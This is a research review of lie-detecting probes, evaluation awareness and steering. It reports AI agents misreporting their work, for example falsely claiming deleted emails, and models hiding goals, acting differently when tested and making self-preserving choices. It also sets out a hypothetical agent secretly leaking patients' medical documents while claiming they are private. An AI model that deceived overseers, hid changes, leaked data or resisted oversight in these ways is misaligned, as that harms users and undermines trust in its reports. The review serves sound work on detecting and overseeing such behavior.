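Labels can also come from records of what an agent did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, then compared the agents' reports with the tool results the agents had already received. One agent reported that it had deleted a set of emails when it had deleted none. The researchers then gave the transcripts to a separate model and applied probes to its activations. For explicit false claims, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8 percent of them at a false-alarm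 rate of 2 percent and 18.9 percent at 1 percent. Because the activations came from the separate model, they could not show what the agent had believed when it wrote its report.

| Test | How the researchers set the label | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing scenarios, corrected cutoff | A fictional situation that encourages deception | 73.2% | 1% |
| Hidden goal denied to business customers | Training, plus a check of the written reasoning | 94% | 2% |
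| Same denial to free customers | Same goal, which the model may not believe it has here | 2% | 2% |
| False claims in agents' reports | Records of tool use | 56.8% | 2% |
| Same claims, stricter cutoff | Records of tool use | 18.9% | 1% |

A single probe for all deception may not be the best goal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with one general probe and by 0.108 when the best probe for each type of deception was chosen afterward. The second figure is a ceiling, since a developer must choose before seeing the results. When Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the same group's more varied data, its median balanced accuracy was 0.81 instead of 0.84.

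Probes for deception will probably also miss models that don't recognize their behavior as wrong. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports this pattern in small models trained to be hostile toward users who asked about losing weight. Probes detected the version trained with no justification for its hostility more than 95 percent of the time, but mostly missed the version trained to present hostility as protecting the user.

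### Making a test look like real use

Tests of harmful behavior are hard to interpret when the model recognizes them as tests. In the system card (the report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model had often written that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

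Steering against this signal is one of the more promising uses of editing what a model recognizes, because the edit doesn't have to supply any missing fact about the world. But it is hard to check whether the steering worked, because a model that stops writing "this is a test" may still believe it.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, solved this by creating a behavior whose cause they knew. They trained a model to add type hints, optional labels for the kinds of values in Python code, when it recognized a test but not in real use. A steering vector built from the model before this training made the trained model write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This is good evidence that steering can work, although type hints are harmless and the researchers had trained in the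 difference themselves.

The effect varies in models without such a planted behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results on three tasks, that random vectors reproduced none of these effects, and that accuracy on general tasks fell modestly. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test awareness in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model hardly changed its rate of self-preserving choices, but that steering toward awareness lowered the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 percent.

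The first Nemotron result is less reassuring because the model may have had little test awareness to suppress. Without steering, it used words suggesting such awareness in only 0.8 percent of responses. The second result indicates that a model which did recognize the test might have looked safer than it is.

Anthropic has used similar edits on its own models. Longterm Wiki reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about being tested 80 percent of the time, and that suppressing features such as "fake or suspicious content" reduced this to between 0 and 40 percent. The rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 percent. For Claude Mythos Preview, the summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and self-preservation. Even with steering, the model showed misaligned behavior less often than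 two earlier Claude models did without it.

An increase in harmful behavior after such an edit has at least two explanations. The model may have been behaving well because it recognized the test. Or the edit may have weakened its ability to recognize suspicious requests, which it would also need to refuse real ones. The second explanation fits the increased help with misuse particularly well. An experimenter could distinguish the two by giving the edited model harmful requests that look like ordinary use. If the edit makes the model comply with more of these requests too, it has changed more than the model's belief about being tested.

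Models may also learn to notice the edit. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes models that were trained to detect steering and recognized up to 95.5 percent of vectors for new concepts, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. They needed the training to do this, and it didn't help them resist the steering. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will never detect steering.

### One data leak, with and without the agent's knowledge

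Suppose an agent writes software that lets a clinic's patients upload medical documents. In one version, the agent knowingly adds code that sends copies to an outside server. In another, it forgets to check file names, so an attacker can open other patients' documents. Both times, it tells the clinic that only staff and the patient who uploaded a file can read it. The statement is false in both cases, but the agent is lying only in the first, because there it knows the statement is false.

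In the first version, there is a lie for a probe to detect. Tests may find nothing, since an agent that wants to leak the documents could make the code behave normally until real patients use it. Anthropic's case studies include agents that hid code changes and altered records. Reading an agent's latent knowledge could be especially useful here, because the agent knows about a change that the people checking its work haven't seen.

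In the second version, a perfect lie detector should flag nothing. A probe for security flaws might react if the agent had partly recognized the missing check, and the modest results on vulnerable code suggest this can happen. If the agent had not recognized it at all, only something outside the agent, such as an attempt to open another patient's file, could reveal the flaw.

Suppose there are 10,000 such code changes, of which 10 contain deliberate leaks and 200 contain flaws the agent didn't notice. A lie detector catches 90 percent of the deliberate leaks and flags 1 percent of the other changes. External tests catch 60 percent of the unnoticed flaws but only 30 percent of the deliberate leaks.

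| Check | Deliberate leaks missed (of 10) | Mistakes missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 1 | 198 |
| External tests | 7 | 80 |
| Both, if their failures are unrelated | About 1 | 79 |

The detector flags about 109 changes. Among the other 9,891 changes, 2.0 percent are harmful, compared with 2.1 percent before the check, so a developer who labeled them "safe" would be almost as wrong as one who had labeled every change safe. But adding the detector to the tests reduces the number of missed deliberate leaks from seven to about one.

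The best case for using latent knowledge is that it can add to existing checks. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful even if it's no more accurate than those checks, provided it makes different errors. It can also take little enough compute to run on every step, whereas a thorough security review may be practical for only a few changes. And models can contain information that their outputs don't reveal, so ignoring their internal signals would waste evidence.

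The case against relying on latent knowledge alone is equally strong for mistakes and side effects. More capable agents may notice more of their own errors, but the detector gives no warning of the errors they still miss, so sincere coding errors need a separate check. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update also covers risk that a model adds unintentionally through a misaligned action.

A gated edit that stops the agent and calls a reviewer whenever the lie detector fires could prevent most of the deliberate leaks. Removing the direction that the detector reads would be much worse, because the detector would stop firing while the leaks continued.

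Simpler ways of asking a model what it knows are worth trying before any of this. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the secrets was to write the beginning of a reply and have the model continue it, which doesn't require reading activations.

### What a developer should show

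The evidence required depends on what a silent detector is supposed to justify. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors contribute to a broader set of checks, from a strong hope, that they support confident claims about what a model believes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, asks it once, and the detector doesn't fire:

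chance of a hidden goal after no alarm = 0.1 × (1 − recall) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − recall) + 0.9 × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

With a recall of 94 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. With a recall of 2 percent, as for Bird Labs' free customers, the chance stays at 10 percent. The developer can't tell from the lack of an alarm which recall applies.

Before relying on a detector or an edit to one, the developer should therefore show:

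1. **What the claim is about.** Evidence that an agent isn't lying supports a claim about its honesty. A claim that its code is safe also needs tests of the code.
2. **How the labels were set.** For lies, there should be evidence that the model held the contrary belief in the situation where it spoke. For harm, the labels should come from outcomes or tests that don't depend on the detector.
3. **Recall and false alarms at a cutoff fixed in advance.** An AUROC isn't enough, and the number of cases matters. Even if a detector misses none of 59 independent lies, its true miss rate could be almost 5 percent.
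4. **Separate results for each kind of case.** These should include kinds of deception absent from training, different customers or roles, and cases in which the model believes its false statement.
5. **Controls for easier signals.** In one test in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes distinguished instructions to lie from instructions to be honest even when the inserted responses made no claim that could be a lie. The developer should run the same control and compare the detector with simply asking the model.
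6. **Performance under pressure to evade it.** Cooney and colleagues recommend contests in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to catch them. They warn that a capable model might make its lies easy to catch during such a contest and hide them better in real use. The first team must also prove that its models are lying, which favors lies that some method can already detect.
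7. **The effect of any edit, measured outside the model.** For test awareness, this means using models whose behavior in real use is known, random vectors, and harmful requests that don't look like tests. For other edits, it means counting the harms prevented and the correct actions spoiled, with a separate monitor that doesn't read the edited signal.
8. **A check on what the detector misses.** Outside reviewers should examine a random sample of unflagged cases, and continue to do so after release. If they review 300 and find no harm, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, or 100 harmful changes in every 10,000.

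Current probes can meet enough of these conditions to help decide which cases people should examine first. But no probe has met enough of them to justify not examining a model's actions when a mistake could seriously harm someone.
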